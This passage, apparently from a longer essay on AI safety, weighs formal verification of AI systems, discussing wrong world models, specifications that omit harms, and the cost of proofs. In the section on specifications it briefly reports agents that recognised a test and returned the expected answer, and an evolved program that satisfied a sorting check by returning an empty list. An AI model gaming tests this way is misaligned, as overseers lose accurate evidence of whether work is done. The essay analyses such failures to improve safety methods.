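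Ding and Wang admit that their evidence is thin. Their strongest case is business purchasing, and they present pharmaceutical supply and healthcare as predictions. Both authors work at Alibaba, whose trading platforms are the sort of environment they recommend. They have a good argument that dependable environments help agents, but this is a much weaker claim than saying agents cannot work without such environments.

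### The world model may be wrong

Every guarantee discussed so far depends on a description of the system's surroundings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the approach fails for this reason when AI acts in the physical world. A proof is a deduction from a complete set of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to one. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to get. Dickson says engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that the approach's leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

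Suppose someone spills oil on the loading dock, so that the robot slides towards the edge with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. From five cells away, its chance of falling is now about 0.014, more than 800 times the certified limit. The proof contains no mistake, but the limit it establishes holds only for a dry floor.

The problem is far worse in biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one group of proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

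Some proponents accept most of Dickson's points but reject his conclusion. They expect much more powerful adversaries within a decade, so they think stronger guarantees are worth a great effort. They also expect AI to become much better at mathematics. That would greatly reduce the effort of producing proofs, but it does little to answer Dickson, because a prover can't work out from mathematics alone whether there is oil on the floor.

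A better answer is to use a deliberately pessimistic model. ARIA wanted its languages to describe a range of possible behaviour that is sure to include the real behaviour. On the dock, engineers could assume only that the chance of sliding is at most 0.3. The certificate (3/7)^d then holds for both dry and oily floors, but the limit from five cells away rises to 0.014. If they must allow for a chance of sliding above one half, no useful limit remains. A more pessimistic model therefore gives a weaker guarantee, and for a virus or an economy the guarantee might be too weak to be worth proving.

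Ammann also proposes comparing the model with sensor readings during use, so that a backup controller can take over when they disagree. This is the same remedy as a safe stop outside the domain, and it has the same weakness if the backup depends on the faulty model.

Engineers will probably ask AI to write many of these models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this. Five language models wrote formal world models of nine simple games with known rules. Of the 135 world models, 134 ran without internal errors, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it in 8 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 27.

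These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because two good descriptions can divide a game into different states and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. But a verifier would have accepted nearly all the descriptions, and a check for internal errors cannot show which ones describe the right game.

Dickson's objection is therefore strongest in hospitals and laboratories and weakest in software. A firewall receives messages in formats that people defined, and, hardware faults aside, its designers can write down every relevant rule. This is close to the prepared domain that the safety claim depends on, and ARIA has now chosen to work there.

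### The specification may omit a harm

Even a perfect world model doesn't help prevent a harm that the specification leaves out. ARIA expects proofs to be harder to cheat than tests, because a proof covers every case and a test covers only a few. Requiring a proof would have stopped the agents that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, but not the evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list, because its output is provably in order for every possible input. To rule that program out, the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

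Any programmer can see that these two conditions are enough for sorting. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for a town's bridge or a patient's treatment, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems show how much harm an omission can do when a system optimises strongly.

Ding and Wang offer a limit on the loss from a faulty check. Suppose the score never exceeds C in size, and let ε measure how far the outcomes as the checker records them diverge from the real ones. The average recorded score then differs from the true one by at most

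C × √(2ε)

If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2. This bound is reassuring only if ε stays small while the system optimises. A system that finds outcomes the checker misjudges will produce more of them, so ε will grow.

Ammann treats the problem partly as finding out what people want. She proposes tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions, and public deliberation about which risks are acceptable. These would uncover some omissions, such as a fire door that a warehouse worker remembers. They would help less with harms nobody has encountered, like the radio that evolved from a circuit board.

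### The proof may cost too much

The effort required has been the main practical obstacle to formal verification. One component HACMS used was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers published their proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on some 8,700 lines of code. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with program size, while AI has made it possible to write programs with very little effort. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote 16,000 lines of scientific software by itself.

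Chip designers limit this work by proving only small parts correct, such as the circuit for division, and testing the whole chip with random inputs. The same approach would suit many AI systems, but it relies on testing to check how the parts interact.

When proofs take a lot of work, developers are also under pressure to skip them. A gatekeeper has to block any action it can't prove safe, even a harmless one, while a competitor without a gatekeeper would go ahead. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

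AI may well greatly reduce this effort, since a machine can check a proof without relying on the prover. If it does, people will depend more on the specification and the assumptions, as Ammann points out. They may also need AI to help write those, and the proof checker gives no protection there, because it accepts any valid proof, even one about a world model from which the AI has left out the fire door.
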